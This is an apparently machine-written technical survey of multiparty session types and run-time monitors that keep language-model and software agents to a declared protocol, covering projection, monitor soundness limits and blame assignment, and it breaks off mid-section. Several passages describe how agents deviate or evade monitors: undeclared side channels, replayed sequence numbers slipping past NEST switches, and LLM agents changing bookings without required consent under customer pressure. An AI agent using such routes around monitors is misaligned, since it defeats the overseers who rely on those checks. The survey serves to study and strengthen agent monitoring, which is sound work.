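# Guarantees in multi-agent systems when some AI agents deviate from declared behaviour

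## Declared protocols and the ways an agent can depart from them

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that each act on their own and coordinate by exchanging messages. Some are ordinary software, and others are agents built on large language models, in which a model reads the conversation so far and its output determines the next message. The group needs a protocol, which is a shared rule for who sends what to whom, in which order and with which choices. A *participant* is anything that plays a role in a protocol, whether program, language-model agent or person. A participant is *compliant* in a given run if it follows the declared protocol in that run. Any departure is a *deviation*, whether it comes from error, crash, compromise or intent.

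Computer scientists have strong theorems about groups in which every participant complies with the declared protocol. These theorems guarantee that no participant receives a message it cannot handle or waits forever. They no longer apply once one participant deviates, and what can still be proved depends on the kind of deviation and how much of it the others can see.

Most of these theorems come from the study of session types. A session is one conversation from its opening message to its end, and a *session type* describes it precisely enough for a compiler to check a program against the description. The session types of the 1990s covered two parties. In 2008, *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, by Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, extended them to any number of parties, because describing each pair in a three-party conversation separately loses the order of events between the pairs.

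### A purchase among three agents

Take a purchase among a buyer agent B, a seller agent S and a payment agent P. B sends S a request, and S sends back a quote. B then tells S either accept or reject. After accept, B sends P the message pay, P sends S paid, and S sends B a receipt. After reject, B sends P cancel. Written from the outside, as a *global protocol*, the whole conversation looks like this:

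```
B -> S : request(text)
S -> B : quote(amount)
B -> S : { accept.  B -> P : pay(amount)
                    P -> S : paid(amount)
                    S -> B : receipt(text)
                    end,

           reject.  B -> P : cancel
                    end }
```

An arrow connects the sender to the receiver. The word after the colon is the message's label, and the brackets hold the type of its content. The braces mark a choice made by the sender, B.

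Nobody runs this text. Each agent runs its own code, so each needs its own part of the protocol, its *local type*. The procedure that derives the local types is *projection*. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2026), in *Less is More Revisited*, define it by cases. Suppose a protocol opens with a message from $q$ to $r$, with a label $m_i$ and a continuation $G_i$ for each option $i$. Leaving out the content types, its projection onto a participant $p$ is

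$$
(q \to r : \{m_i.G_i\}_{i \in I}) \upharpoonright p =
\begin{cases}
r\,!\,\{m_i.(G_i \upharpoonright p)\}_{i\in I} & \text{if } p = q\\
q\,?\,\{m_i.(G_i \upharpoonright p)\}_{i\in I} & \text{if } p = r\\
\bigsqcap_{i\in I} (G_i \upharpoonright p) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

So the sender gets a send (`!`) and the receiver gets a receive (`?`). A bystander skips the message and gets the merge ($\sqcap$) of what it would have to do in each branch. For the purchase this yields three local types:

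```
B :  S!request(text). S?quote(amount).
     S!{ accept. P!pay(amount). S?receipt(text). end,
         reject. P!cancel. end }

S :  B?request(text). B!quote(amount).
     B?{ accept. P?paid(amount). B!receipt(text). end,
         reject. end }

P :  B?{ pay(amount). S!paid(amount). end,
         cancel. end }
```

P takes no part in the accept-or-reject exchange, so its local type comes from merging its behaviour in the two branches. In one branch P waits for pay from B, and in the other it waits for cancel from B. Two receives from the same sender with different labels merge into a single receive that offers both, so P can wait for B's message and follow the branch that matches its label.

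Without the cancel message, P has nothing left to do in the reject branch, so its part there is `end`. Projection then fails because a pending receive does not merge with `end`. It should fail, because after a rejection P would wait for a payment that nobody will send, and could not tell whether the sale was lost or the buyer was just slow.

The problem is worse if the bystander must *send* something that depends on a choice it never saw. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) gives the example of an arbiter who picks a leader from two candidates and informs only the winner, after which the loser must tell the winner that it lost. This instruction is clear in the description of the whole protocol, but the loser cannot carry it out because it does not know that it lost. Some versions of the theory exclude such protocols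 by a separate condition. For example, *role enabling*, in *Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an Actor Language* (2021), requires that after a choice each role receive a message before it communicates any further.

Projection can fail even when a protocol is implementable. The 2008 merge rule required a bystander to behave identically in every branch, so projection fails even for the purchase protocol with its cancel message. Hou and colleagues' rule fails if S, who also knows of the rejection, sends P the cancel message rather than B doing so. P could wait for whichever message comes first, but the rule does not merge receives from different senders. Stutz and D'Osualdo's framework handles protocols in which a participant listens to two peers at once. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) define a projection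 that adds control messages announcing the chosen branch to the participants who need to know it, so the designer does not have to add them. They also show that some such message is unavoidable. If one participant privately tosses a coin to decide whether a loop repeats, and another must perform one step per round, the second can keep count only if the first keeps sending it messages.

### What follows when everyone complies

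Honda and colleagues list three properties that session types are meant to secure.

*Safety* means that something bad never happens, in this case that a participant receives a message it cannot handle. For example, a buyer waiting for a quote never gets a receipt instead. In the exact definition of Hou and colleagues, whenever one participant is ready to send to another that is ready to receive from it, the receiver has a branch for the message's label with a compatible content type. This must hold in every state the session can reach.

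*Progress* means that the conversation does not get stuck before it has finished. The weaker form, deadlock-freedom, requires that if no further message can pass, every participant has reached its `end`. The stronger form, liveness, requires that every pending send or receive eventually goes through, provided the run is fair, meaning that no transmission that can take place is put off forever. If B and S could haggle for as many rounds as they liked, the session would never deadlock, since messages would keep passing, but P might wait forever. Projection in Hou and colleagues' system rejects that version of the protocol because P's part in the haggling branch does not merge with its part in the others.

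*Session fidelity* means that the messages follow the declared script.

An agent can easily preserve safety while blocking progress. Suppose a cautious buyer, B, accepts the quote but waits for its receipt before it pays. It passes a check against two-party descriptions alone, because it exchanges accept and then receipt with S, and pay with P. But S is waiting for paid, P for pay, and B for the receipt, so no further message is ever sent, even though no wrong message has been sent. *A Very Gentle Introduction to Multiparty Session Types* makes the same argument with a customer, a travel agency and a hotel. The cautious buyer immediately fails a check against the local type projected from the global protocol, because that type puts pay before receipt.

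Hou and colleagues prove that if every participant's program type-checks against its local type, no run ever reaches a communication error. If, in addition, the programs take part in a single session, each plays exactly one role in it, and recursive programs communicate before they loop, then the programs also follow the global protocol, never deadlock, and complete every pending send and receive.

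The single-session condition is a serious restriction for agents, which often hold several conversations at once. For example, the same B and S might be carrying out two purchases. B withholds payment in the first purchase until it has the receipt from the second, while S withholds that receipt until it has word of payment in the first. Neither sale can then finish, even though every message so far is legal in its own session.

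Hou and colleagues also work in a synchronous setting, where a message passes only when sender and receiver are both ready. Agents more often put messages in a queue and continue without waiting for the receiver. The 2008 paper already covered queues, and *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) proves deadlock-freedom and liveness for asynchronous sessions, again by projection from a global protocol.

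The purchase protocol relies on the more generous merge rule, which lets P wait for either pay or cancel. That rule was introduced after 2008, and about a decade after the first multiparty systems, Scalas and Yoshida found that several published safety proofs for systems with the rule were broken. Those proofs assumed that any two participants have mirror-image views of their dealings with each other. In the purchase, S and P do not, because whether P ever sends S a paid message depends on what B chose, so S's dealings with P can't be described without B. Hou and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one that survives each step, namely that every participant's current type remains a safe substitute for the projection of what is left of the global protocol. They stress that the theorem was right all along and only the proofs were wrong. Still, the error went unnoticed in published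 proofs for years, even though it arises in a protocol as ordinary as a purchase the buyer can decline.

### The premise that fails for a language model

The theorem requires every participant to type-check. As Yoshida and Gheri put it, local conformance of *all* participants induces global conformance, and the proof allows no exceptions. A type-checker goes through a program's text and confirms that each path sends and receives what the local type requires. A language model has no such text, only weights and a sampling procedure that give a probability for each possible next output, and no compiler can go through these and confirm that receipt never precedes paid. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) notes that session types assume every party is a program that can be type-checked, and that LLMs do not meet this assumption.

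Developers usually write the protocol into the model's instructions, with nothing to ensure that the model follows it. Sikaroudi tested this approach on τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays an airline's service agent and another plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if asked again. The standard agent changed a booking without an explicit yes in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, and in 29 of the 128 runs counted with Claude Haiku 5.5. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent got an explicit yes before every change on all 50 tasks.

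The study covers one domain, with simulated customers and a pressure script that Sikaroudi wrote, so its rates should not be generalised far. The more important finding is that agents complied only some of the time, and how often depended on what the other party wrote. The theorem assumes that every agent always follows its protocol. If B is a model that pays after accepting only nine times in ten, that hypothesis is false and the conclusion about the whole session no longer follows, including the part about S and P, whose programs are flawless.

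Bollig and colleagues keep part of the theorem by putting the model inside an ordinary program and treating each model call as an opaque function with a typed result. The program does the sending and receiving, so projection can guarantee its coordination and freedom from deadlock. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the model's output is correct or whether the task succeeds. This approach works if somebody controls the program around every model in the session. When another company runs an agent, a run-time monitor can instead watch the agent's messages as they pass and block the illegal ones.

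### Six kinds of deviation

Deviations are better sorted by their effect on the messages than by the agent's motive. A confused model and a malicious one can send the same premature receipt, and S's peers see only the receipt.

**A message out of order.** S sends the receipt straight after accept, before P has reported paid. This breaks session fidelity and puts S at risk, because B now holds proof of a payment it has not made. B may never notice if messages wait in a queue, because it can pay P and then find the receipt where it expects one. Only an observer who sees both the messages S receives and those it sends can tell that the order was wrong. If S had sent the receipt instead of the quote, B would have had no branch for it, and safety would have failed too.

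**Silence.** B accepts and never pays. Every message so far is legal, and the protocol sets no deadline, so at no point has B visibly broken it. The liveness theorem avoids this problem by assuming fairness, which rules out a participant that could send a message but never does. S is waiting for paid from P, so it cannot tell whether B failed to pay or P failed to report the payment.

In a **crash**, P stops and never acts again. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, 2023) calls this a crash-stop failure and observes that session type theory commonly assumes it cannot happen. If P stops before B has decided, no money is at stake yet. If it stops between pay and paid, the money may have moved while S waits for news and B waits for a receipt. The purchase protocol has no branch for either case, and a protocol needs one to survive a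 crash. A lost message can look the same from outside, so a compliant P on a bad network can be mistaken for a crashed one. *Multiparty Session Types for Distributed and Failure-Prone Systems* (Le Brun, 2026) notes that most session type theories also assume that communication errors do not occur.

**False content.** B sends pay, the bank declines the transfer, and P reports paid(120) to S anyway. The label is right, the content is an amount as declared, and the message comes at its proper place in the sequence. All three guarantees hold, and S ships goods for nothing. The theory was built this way on purpose: session types, as Hou and colleagues describe them, abstract away from concrete values. Bollig and colleagues point to an extension of the protocol language Scribble that also verifies data, and a check of that kind could catch a reported payment that differs from the quote. It could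 not catch this one, because the missing fact is in a bank account and not in any message. (If B had never sent pay at all, P's report would also be out of order, but S could not see that either.)

**Conflicting statements to different peers.** Suppose B sends `accept` to S and `cancel` to P. Both messages are legal, but P finishes while S waits for a `paid` message that will not come. If B instead sends `reject` to S and `pay` to P, P takes the money and sends `paid` to S after S's conversation has ended. S receives an unexpected message, which violates safety. Neither S nor P can detect the contradiction alone, but they would find it immediately if they compared what B had told them. A participant that may behave arbitrarily, including in this way, is called *Byzantine*, and there are known limits on how many Byzantine participants a group can tolerate and still agree.

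**An undeclared channel.** S emails B to offer a discount for paying directly. B accepts, then sends reject to S and cancel to P, so the record shows a complete and flawless session in which no sale took place. Stutz and D'Osualdo assume that participants interact only by passing messages over reliable channels, and the email breaks that assumption. Their theorem remains true of the declared messages but no longer describes the purchase. A hidden channel can also stall the visible session, for instance if S withholds its receipt until B sends a private message.

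The table shows how each kind of departure affects the three guarantees. It uses session fidelity in the 2008 sense, which requires only that the messages actually exchanged follow the protocol.

| Deviation | In the purchase | Safety | Progress | Session fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message out of order | S sends receipt before paid | Threatened if the receiver has no branch for the message | Threatened if the receiver cannot continue | Broken |
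| Silence | B accepts and never pays | Holds | Broken: S and P wait | Holds so far, but the script stays unfinished |
| Crash | P stops | Holds | Broken, unless the protocol has a branch for the crash | Holds so far, but the script stays unfinished |
| False content | P reports a payment that never came | Holds | Holds | Holds; the truth of a message lies outside all three |
| Conflicting statements | B tells S accept and P cancel | Threatened: after reject to S and pay to P, S gets an unexpected paid | Broken: S waits for paid | Broken |
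| Undeclared channel | B and S settle the sale by email | Holds for declared messages | Threatened if someone waits for an undeclared message | Holds on the record, which no longer matches events |

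## Run-time monitors that block messages outside the protocol

A *monitor* is a trusted component on the path of a participant's messages. It compares each message with the participant's local type and can reject those that the type forbids. Unlike a type-checker, it needs only the participant's messages, not its code. Someone other than the participant has to run the monitor, and the results below do not hold if the participant can tamper with it or send messages around it.

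### From a local type to an automaton

A monitor steps through a finite automaton, which is a list of states with the messages allowed in each and the state that each message leads to. Building one from a local type is mechanical. Every point between two actions becomes a state, and every send or receive becomes a transition to the next state. A choice produces a state with several transitions, a loop leads back to an earlier state, and `end` produces a state with no transitions. The seller's local type from the purchase gives six states:

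| State | Message the type allows | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | request, from B | 1 |
| 1 | quote, to B | 2 |
| 2 | accept, from B | 3 |
| 2 | reject, from B | 5 |
| 3 | paid, from P | 4 |
| 4 | receipt, to B | 5 |
| 5 | none | |

Let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ after message $a$, if the table has such a row. A simple monitor then repeats one step:

$$
\text{step}(q,a) =
\begin{cases}
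\text{forward } a \text{ and move to } \delta(q,a) & \text{if } \delta(q,a) \text{ exists}\\
\text{reject } a \text{ and stay in } q & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose S sends B the receipt before P has reported any payment. The request has moved the monitor from state 0 to state 1, the quote to state 2, and B's accept to state 3. State 3 has a single row, for paid from P, so the monitor rejects the receipt. B never sees it, and the monitor stays in state 3.

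The monitor has to sit at S, because the wrong order cannot be detected from B's own traffic. Even at S, the monitor can miss a violation if messages wait in a queue. Once the *paid* message has passed the monitor, S can send the receipt without having read *paid*, and the messages are the same as if S had read it first.

In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) compare two places for a monitor when a trusted server talks to an unknown client. In the first design, the server reports every message to a monitor that only listens. This adds no delay to the messages, but the server stays exposed to whatever the client sends. In the second, the monitor is a proxy that every message must pass through. The proxy can block a bad message, but it adds some delay, and the conversation stops if it crashes. Bartolo Burlò et al. choose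 the proxy. Their monitor checks the label of each message and the type of its content, so it would also stop a quote whose amount is not a number.

### Guarantees for a network of monitored participants

A good monitor should catch every violation and raise no false alarms, so that compliant participants can carry on as if it weren't there. A monitor can easily meet the first requirement alone by blocking every message, or the second alone by forwarding every message.

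Bocchi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, place one trusted monitor at each participant and let the messages travel asynchronously. Each monitor checks what its participant sends and what it receives, so it protects the participant from the others and the others from the participant. They prove these results:

- *Local safety*: a monitored participant respects its local type.
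- *Global safety*: the same holds across a network of many participants.
- *Local transparency*: a monitored participant behaves equivalently to an unmonitored one that complies by itself.
- *Global transparency*: a fully monitored network behaves equivalently to an unmonitored network in which everyone complies.
- *Session fidelity*: the overall flow of messages between the participants matches the global protocol.

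Under these results, a participant that cannot be type-checked, such as a language model, can have a monitor instead. If B is a language model and P is ordinary software that has passed the type-checker, P can run with its monitor switched off. However, none of the five results guarantees that the conversation finishes.

These monitors also stop some of the conflicting statements that S and P cannot detect on their own. If B sends accept to S and then cancel to P, both messages pass through B's monitor, which blocks the cancel because B's local type allows only pay to P after accept. The protocol can also attach conditions to values. In a cash-machine example, Bocchi and colleagues let a client withdraw only a positive amount no greater than the balance the server has just sent. B's monitor could likewise require the payment to equal the quote, since both messages pass through it. Such conditions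 do not help if P reports a payment that the bank declined, or if B and S settle the sale by email.

*Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) treats each participant as a black box whose structure is unknown but whose behaviour can be observed, whereas Bocchi and colleagues model each participant as a fully specified process. It still assumes that a black box takes only finitely many internal steps in a row, is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment, and does nothing after it has ended. The second assumption is restrictive for agents because it excludes any agent that can either wait for a reply or send a reminder.

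In their method, when a participant makes a choice that others depend on, its monitor also sends them the chosen label. This lets the method handle the version of the purchase without the cancel message, which ordinary projection rejects. After B accepts or rejects, the monitors of B and S would each forward the label to P, and P's monitor would enter an error state if the two labels differed. P's program has to be able to read these forwarded labels, so the method does not treat it entirely as a black box.

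For such networks they prove a soundness theorem and a transparency theorem. A participant meets the condition they call satisfaction if, together with its monitor, it sends only what the protocol allows, handles every message the protocol may bring, and acts when it is its turn. By the soundness theorem, if all participants meet this condition, the network follows the global protocol and never reaches an error. By the transparency theorem, such a participant has the same observable behaviour with and without its monitor, as long as the others send only messages that the protocol allows.

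"Soundness" here describes a network of correct participants, and the theorem does not cover a participant that deviates. Other papers use the word differently. Bocchi and colleagues describe local safety as the soundness of monitoring. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues use "soundness" to mean no false alarms, as do Larsen, Scalas and colleagues (2026) in *NEST*, a system that puts the monitors into network switches.

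| Work | What soundness means there | Setting | Response to a bad message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bocchi and colleagues | A monitored participant keeps to its local type | Many parties, asynchronous | Drops it |
| van den Heuvel and colleagues | If every participant satisfies the protocol, so does the network | Many parties, asynchronous | Signals an error that spreads to the others |
| Bartolo Burlò and colleagues | The monitor flags only components that fail the type-check | Two parties, synchronous | Halts the session |
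| Larsen and colleagues | The monitors never reject messages when every host complies | Many parties, asynchronous | Drops it; over TCP, also closes the session |

### No monitor is both sound and complete

*Complete* is the usual word for a monitor that misses no violations. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues define both properties against the type-checker. Write $\vdash C : T$ if component $C$ type-checks against session type $T$. A monitor $M$ for $T$ is then sound or complete if, for every component $C$,

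$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sound:} \quad & M \text{ flags } C \text{ in some run} \;\Rightarrow\; \nvdash C : T\\
\text{complete:} \quad & \nvdash C : T \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ flags } C \text{ in some run}
\end{aligned}
$$

Completeness is a weak requirement in that the monitor may miss a violation in one run, provided that it flags the component in some other possible run. Even so, they prove that no session type except the trivial `end` has a monitor that is both sound and complete. Any other type must begin with a receive or a send, and the proof handles each case separately.

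**The type begins with a receive.** Consider only the payment agent's dealings with B, in which it must accept either pay or cancel. Let $C$ be a correct program, and let $C'$ be $C$ with the cancel branch deleted. $C'$ fails the type-check, so a complete monitor must flag it in some run. If the monitor flags $C'$ before exchanging any message with it, nothing in that run depends on which program is behind the monitor, so the monitor can also flag $C$, which is a false alarm. If it flags $C'$ after an exchange, the first message must have been pay, because $C'$ can receive nothing else. After pay, $C$ and $C'$ run identical code, so the same run is possible with $C$ and also ends in a false alarm.

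Now suppose the type begins with a send, as B's does when B must pay. Let $C'$ be a program that has stopped and will never send anything. It fails the type-check, so a complete monitor must flag it in some run, without having received a message from it. The monitor can take exactly the same steps beside a correct program that is about to send pay, and flag that program before its message arrives.

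Both arguments rest on the fact that if two components have produced the same messages so far, any verdict possible for one must be possible for the other. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues reject using a timeout when the component and monitor are each waiting for the other's message, because it would also flag compliant components. If the protocol set a deadline, lateness would itself be a violation, but their session types do not represent time.

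A weaker form of completeness does survive. Take a component that fails the type-check and has no dead code, meaning that each branch of every conditional runs in some execution. Beside the monitor that they generate from the type, this component has at least one run that gets stuck before the session is properly finished, and the other party has sent nothing wrong. The proof yields every way in which this can happen:

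- The component sends a message with a wrong label or the wrong type of content.
- The monitor waits for a message, but the component has stopped or is itself waiting to receive.
- The monitor tries to deliver a message, but the component has no branch for it, is trying to send, or has stopped.
- The session is over, but the component tries to continue.
- The component fails on a faulty expression in its own code.

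Only the first leads to a verdict against the component. Some of the others could be detected if the system also had, for example, a signal that marks the end of a session or a way to notice that the component has crashed. If both sides are waiting for a message, determining whether the component is at fault would require access to its code.

No forbidden message reaches the other party in any of these cases. The unflagged violations are all failures to do something the protocol requires, except when a component continues after the protocol has ended. The dead-code condition excludes a harmless mismatch in the other direction, in which a program fails the type-check because of a branch it can never take.

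These definitions do not apply literally to a language model, but the argument still holds because it depends only on what the monitor can observe. A model that has stopped without replying looks the same to the monitor as one that is still generating its answer.

### NEST: monitors inside the network

Larsen and colleagues move the monitor from the participant's machine to the switch that connects that machine to the network. In a public cloud, for example, the provider could enforce a protocol between customers who do not trust one another, and no customer could disable the monitor.

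NEST builds an automaton from each participant's local type and turns every transition into one row of a table in the switch, like the table for S above. Each packet carries a header with the sender, the receiver, the message label, a session number and a sequence number. The switch looks up the sender, receiver and label together with the current state of that session. If it finds a matching row, it forwards the packet and updates the state; otherwise it drops the packet. The lookup does not cover the content of the message, so the switch also forwards messages that contain a false amount or carry a false label that the protocol allows at that point.

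Messages can arrive out of order on a network, so the automaton needs one change. In the purchase, B sends accept to S and pay to P, and P then sends paid to S. If accept is slow, paid can reach S first. The simple monitor for S would still be in state 2, which has no row for paid, so it would block a legal message from a compliant P. Earlier monitors could buffer the message until it was due, but switches have little memory. NEST therefore accepts an incoming message immediately if S could still use it later, and then removes the branches in which S could not use it. Once paid has arrived early, S's monitor will let an accept message through but block a reject message.

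If B's traffic is not monitored, B can send reject to S but pay to P. Under this rule, if the rejection arrives first, S's monitor blocks P's report of the payment, even though P did nothing wrong. If the report arrives first, the monitor blocks B's rejection. S receives no unexpected messages in either case, but the blocked message does not show who deviated, so assigning blame requires a separate analysis.

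Larsen and colleagues prove that the monitors are transparent. If a network $N$ is *output-live* and *half-duplex*, then

$$
N \;\overset{\tau}{\sim}\; \text{mon}(N)
$$

where $\text{mon}(N)$ is the same network with a monitor at every host. The relation means that each network can match every delivery or reading of a message in the other, and that they still match afterwards. Output-live means that every message sent is eventually read, given fair scheduling. Half-duplex means that any two participants take turns: if B has sent S a message, S must read it before sending B another. The purchase meets both conditions.

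Turn-taking matters because of the monitor's rules for early messages. Suppose B and S each had to send the other an offer before reading the one that came in. B's monitor accepts nothing from S while it waits for B's offer to S, so if S's offer came first, the monitor would drop a legal message. Larsen and colleagues impose the condition to keep the monitor's set of states small. For the same reason, NEST rejects some loops, such as one in which a participant reads a message from each of two senders per round. One sender could run any number of rounds ahead, and the switch would have to keep a count with no upper limit.

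The theorem covers only hosts that follow their types, on an idealised network that delivers every message instantly and loses none, so a monitor that forwarded everything would also satisfy it. The monitors' construction implies that they also stop bad messages, and simulations provide the evidence that they do so in practice.

Larsen and colleagues tested ten protocols with two to seven participants, each in a correct version and a faulty one. They ran the tests over UDP, which sends packets without checking that they arrive, and TCP, which resends lost ones. Over TCP the monitor drops a bad packet and closes the session, so that the packet cannot get through later as a retransmission. The table shows how many packets the monitor accepted and rejected for two of the protocols, BookInfo (an online bookseller's lookup service) and VPN (an authentication protocol with choices and loops). The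 unreliable network lost 1% of packets, duplicated 1% and delayed others by up to 100 milliseconds.

| Network and hosts | BookInfo: accepted / rejected | VPN: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UDP, correct | 800 / 0 | 1950 / 0 |
| UDP, faulty | 800 / 100 | 1950 / 150 |
| Reliable TCP, correct | 800 / 0 | 1950 / 0 |
| Reliable TCP, faulty | 100 / 935 | 1125 / 175 |
| Unreliable TCP, correct | 800 / 3 | 1950 / 166 |
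| Unreliable TCP, faulty | 100 / 712 | 1059 / 510 |

Over UDP and reliable TCP, the monitors rejected no packet from correct hosts in any of the ten protocols. The 166 rejections for correct VPN hosts on the unreliable network were packets that arrived out of order. The monitor drops such packets and waits for TCP to send them again, and it accepted the same number as on the reliable network. Larsen and colleagues wrote the errors in the faulty programs themselves, so the results confirm that the mechanism works but are little evidence of how it handles a sender that is trying to get around it. They point out that a host can get packets past the monitor by using old sequence numbers, because the switch forwards these packets as retransmissions. The receiving program ignores them if it uses NEST's own interface.

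Larsen and colleagues did not measure overhead. They say a meaningful performance evaluation was impossible because their simulation ran on a software switch, whose speed has no bearing on that of real hardware. They expect little or no overhead, because hardware switches ran at constant speed even under full load in earlier measurements. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues benchmarked proxies in ordinary software and report limited overheads.

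NEST also requires every message to fit into a single packet. That suits short requests and replies but not the long texts that language-model agents often exchange.

### Why blocking does not restore progress

S's monitor blocked the early receipt and stayed in state 3. When P reports the payment, the monitor moves to state 4 and would now let a receipt through. But S has already sent its receipt and may have nothing left to do. If so, B has paid and is waiting for a receipt that will not come.

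B is still better off with the monitor than without it, most clearly if S sends a receipt where B expects the quote. B reads messages from the same sender in order. Without a monitor, the receipt goes to the front of B's queue, and B has no branch for it, so B is stuck permanently. Even if S then sends the correct quote, B never reads it because the receipt is ahead of it. Larsen and colleagues give an example of this kind. A monitor keeps the receipt out of the queue, so B can continue as soon as a correct quote arrives.

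But the quote has to come from S. These monitors can remove a participant's messages but cannot write them, and a monitor that made up a price or a receipt would commit S to something S never said. The theorems don't guarantee that a participant will send the message others are waiting for either. Van den Heuvel and colleagues include progress in their definition of satisfaction, so they assume that each participant acts in its turn. Output-liveness, the condition behind NEST's theorem, requires someone to read every message that is sent, but it allows a participant to wait forever for a message that is never sent.

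The UDP tests can give too favourable an impression of blocking. In the faulty version of BookInfo, one service sent two extra messages along with all the messages it was supposed to send. Nothing was missing after the switch dropped the extras, and all 800 legal packets went through. A seller that sends its only receipt too early is a harder case, because blocking that message leaves the buyer without a receipt.

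Dropping the message lets S try again, provided S learns that its receipt was blocked. A second attempt is more useful with a language model, which may then produce the right message, than with a program that repeats the same error every time. The alternative is to end the session, as NEST does over TCP and as van den Heuvel and colleagues do by spreading an error to every participant. B then stops waiting, but if it has already paid, it has no receipt and no session in which to ask for one.

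## Assigning blame when a monitor raises an alarm

After a monitor blocks a message or ends a session, someone has to decide which participant to repair, replace or ask for a refund. The sender of the blocked message is not always at fault. In the purchase, for example, S's monitor can block P's truthful report of a payment because B told S that it had rejected the quote. Programming-language researchers call deciding who is at fault *blame assignment*, and they worked it out for functions inside a single program before applying it to conversations.

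### Contracts between functions

A software contract is a condition that a program checks while it runs. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, start with a function $f$ that accepts integers above 9 and returns integers from 0 to 99. Blame falls on whichever side supplied the bad value, so the caller is to blame if $f$ receives a 5, and $f$ is to blame if it returns 200.

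This gets harder when one function receives another as its argument. Take a function $g$ with the contract

$$
g : (\text{int}[>9] \to \text{int}[0,99]) \to \text{int}[0,99]
$$

When a caller passes a function to $g$, no check can establish whether that function meets its part of the contract, because there is no general way to predict what a function will do on every input. The checker therefore waits until $g$ applies the function, then checks the input and output numbers. If $g$ applies it to 0, which the contract forbids, $g$ is to blame because it supplied the 0. If $g$ applies it to 10, which is allowed, and gets back the forbidden result −10, the caller is to blame because it supplied the function.

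Findler and Felleisen turn this into a rule based on how many arrows each condition is to the left of. If the number is even, $g$ is responsible for the condition, and if it is odd, $g$'s caller is. The condition "above 9" is to the left of two arrows, so $g$ is responsible for it. The inner "0 to 99" is to the left of one, so the caller is responsible for it.

The checker may have to wait a long time to detect a violation. In one example, a module stores a function it receives and applies it only when somebody calls a different part of the module. The checker has to record where the contract was agreed as well as where the violation was detected, or it would blame whoever was using the function at the time.

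In *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) tested experimentally whether such blame leads programmers to the bug. They studied contracts within a program and found that it mostly does.

### Why type-checked code escapes blame

Wadler and Findler (2009), in *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, connect blame to type-checking. They use *casts*, which convert a value from one type to another at run time and carry a label $p$. If a cast fails, it assigns blame either to the code inside it (written $p$) or to the code around it (written $\bar p$). Let Nat be the integers from 0 upwards. When a program applies a function that it has cast from integers to Nat, the cast splits in two:

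$$
(\langle \text{Nat}\to\text{Nat} \Leftarrow \text{Int}\to\text{Int}\rangle^{p}\, f)\;x \;\longrightarrow\; \langle \text{Nat}\Leftarrow\text{Int}\rangle^{p}\,\bigl(f\,(\langle \text{Int}\Leftarrow\text{Nat}\rangle^{\bar p}\,x)\bigr)
$$

The inner cast on $x$ always succeeds, since every Nat is an integer, so the surrounding code is never to blame. The outer cast can fail. For example, if $f$ subtracts 2 and $x$ is 1, the result is −1, and the blame falls on $f$, whose type does not guarantee a Nat result.

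Wadler and Findler prove that a cast to a more precise type never blames the code around it, and a cast to a less precise type never blames the code inside it. So when a cast fails in a program that mixes more and less precisely typed code, the less precisely typed side is at fault.

*Gradual Session Types* (Igarashi, Thiemann and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to two-party conversations. Its system lets a type-checked program communicate with an untyped one, and inserts casts on the channel only where it cannot verify the protocol in advance. In the paper's example, an untyped server negates one number or adds two, using a helper function that takes the number of operands. If the programmer writes 2 for negation, the server receives the client's integer and then tries to receive another, although the protocol requires it to send the result. A cast then fails, and its label points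 to the server's code.

Their system also catches an error that a monitor of messages would miss. Each step of a session should use the channel exactly once, so untyped code gets a reference that locks after one use. If the program loses the reference without using it, the garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory) reports the error. This works because the system can access the program's memory.

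The blame theorem needs one side to have a more precise type than the other. If a cast fails between B, a language model, and P, a type-checked program, the fault lies with B. When the cast is between two models, B and S, the theorem does not determine which is at fault. It also does not determine fault when untyped code creates a channel without a declared session type. Each end then sends the other the type it expects, and if the types do not match, both ends assign blame.

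### Untrusted processes and trusted queues

In *Monitors and Blame Assignment for Higher-Order Session Types*, Jia, Gommerstadt and Pfenning (2016) trust no participant's code. The participants are processes that exchange messages through queues. Each process provides a service on one channel and can be a client on several others, and every channel has a session type. A process can also send one channel over another, which lets the recipient communicate with a third process. As with a function passed as an argument, the monitor can't determine in advance whether the process at the other end will follow the channel's session type, so it has to check the later messages.

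They trust the monitor and the network layer that holds the queues. The monitor cannot access any process's code and works only from four kinds of request: to send, to receive, to start (or *spawn*) a new process, and to connect one channel to another.

The attacker can take over any process at any time and replace its code with anything, subject to one restriction. Write $\text{proc}(c,P)$ for the process that provides channel $c$ and runs code $P$, and $\text{fn}(P)$ for the channel names that occur in $P$. The attacker's move, which they call *havoc*, is

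$$
\text{proc}(c,P) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{proc}(c,Q) \qquad \text{provided } \text{fn}(Q) \subseteq \text{fn}(P)
$$

The new code can use only the channels that the old code already had. Only the two processes at the ends of a channel can use it, and nobody can forge a channel's name. Without this restriction, an attacker in one process could send messages on every channel in the system, and Jia and colleagues see no hope of assigning blame precisely then. For software agents, this means that a hijacked agent must not be able to steal or guess another agent's credentials.

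Processes cannot raise alarms themselves, because a compromised process could accuse anyone.

### Where the monitor should sit

Jia and colleagues compare three places for the monitor. One is a relay that passes each message from one process to the other. But the relay receives a message only after it has travelled through a queue, and by then the monitor cannot identify which process sent it, because several may have had legitimate access to that channel.

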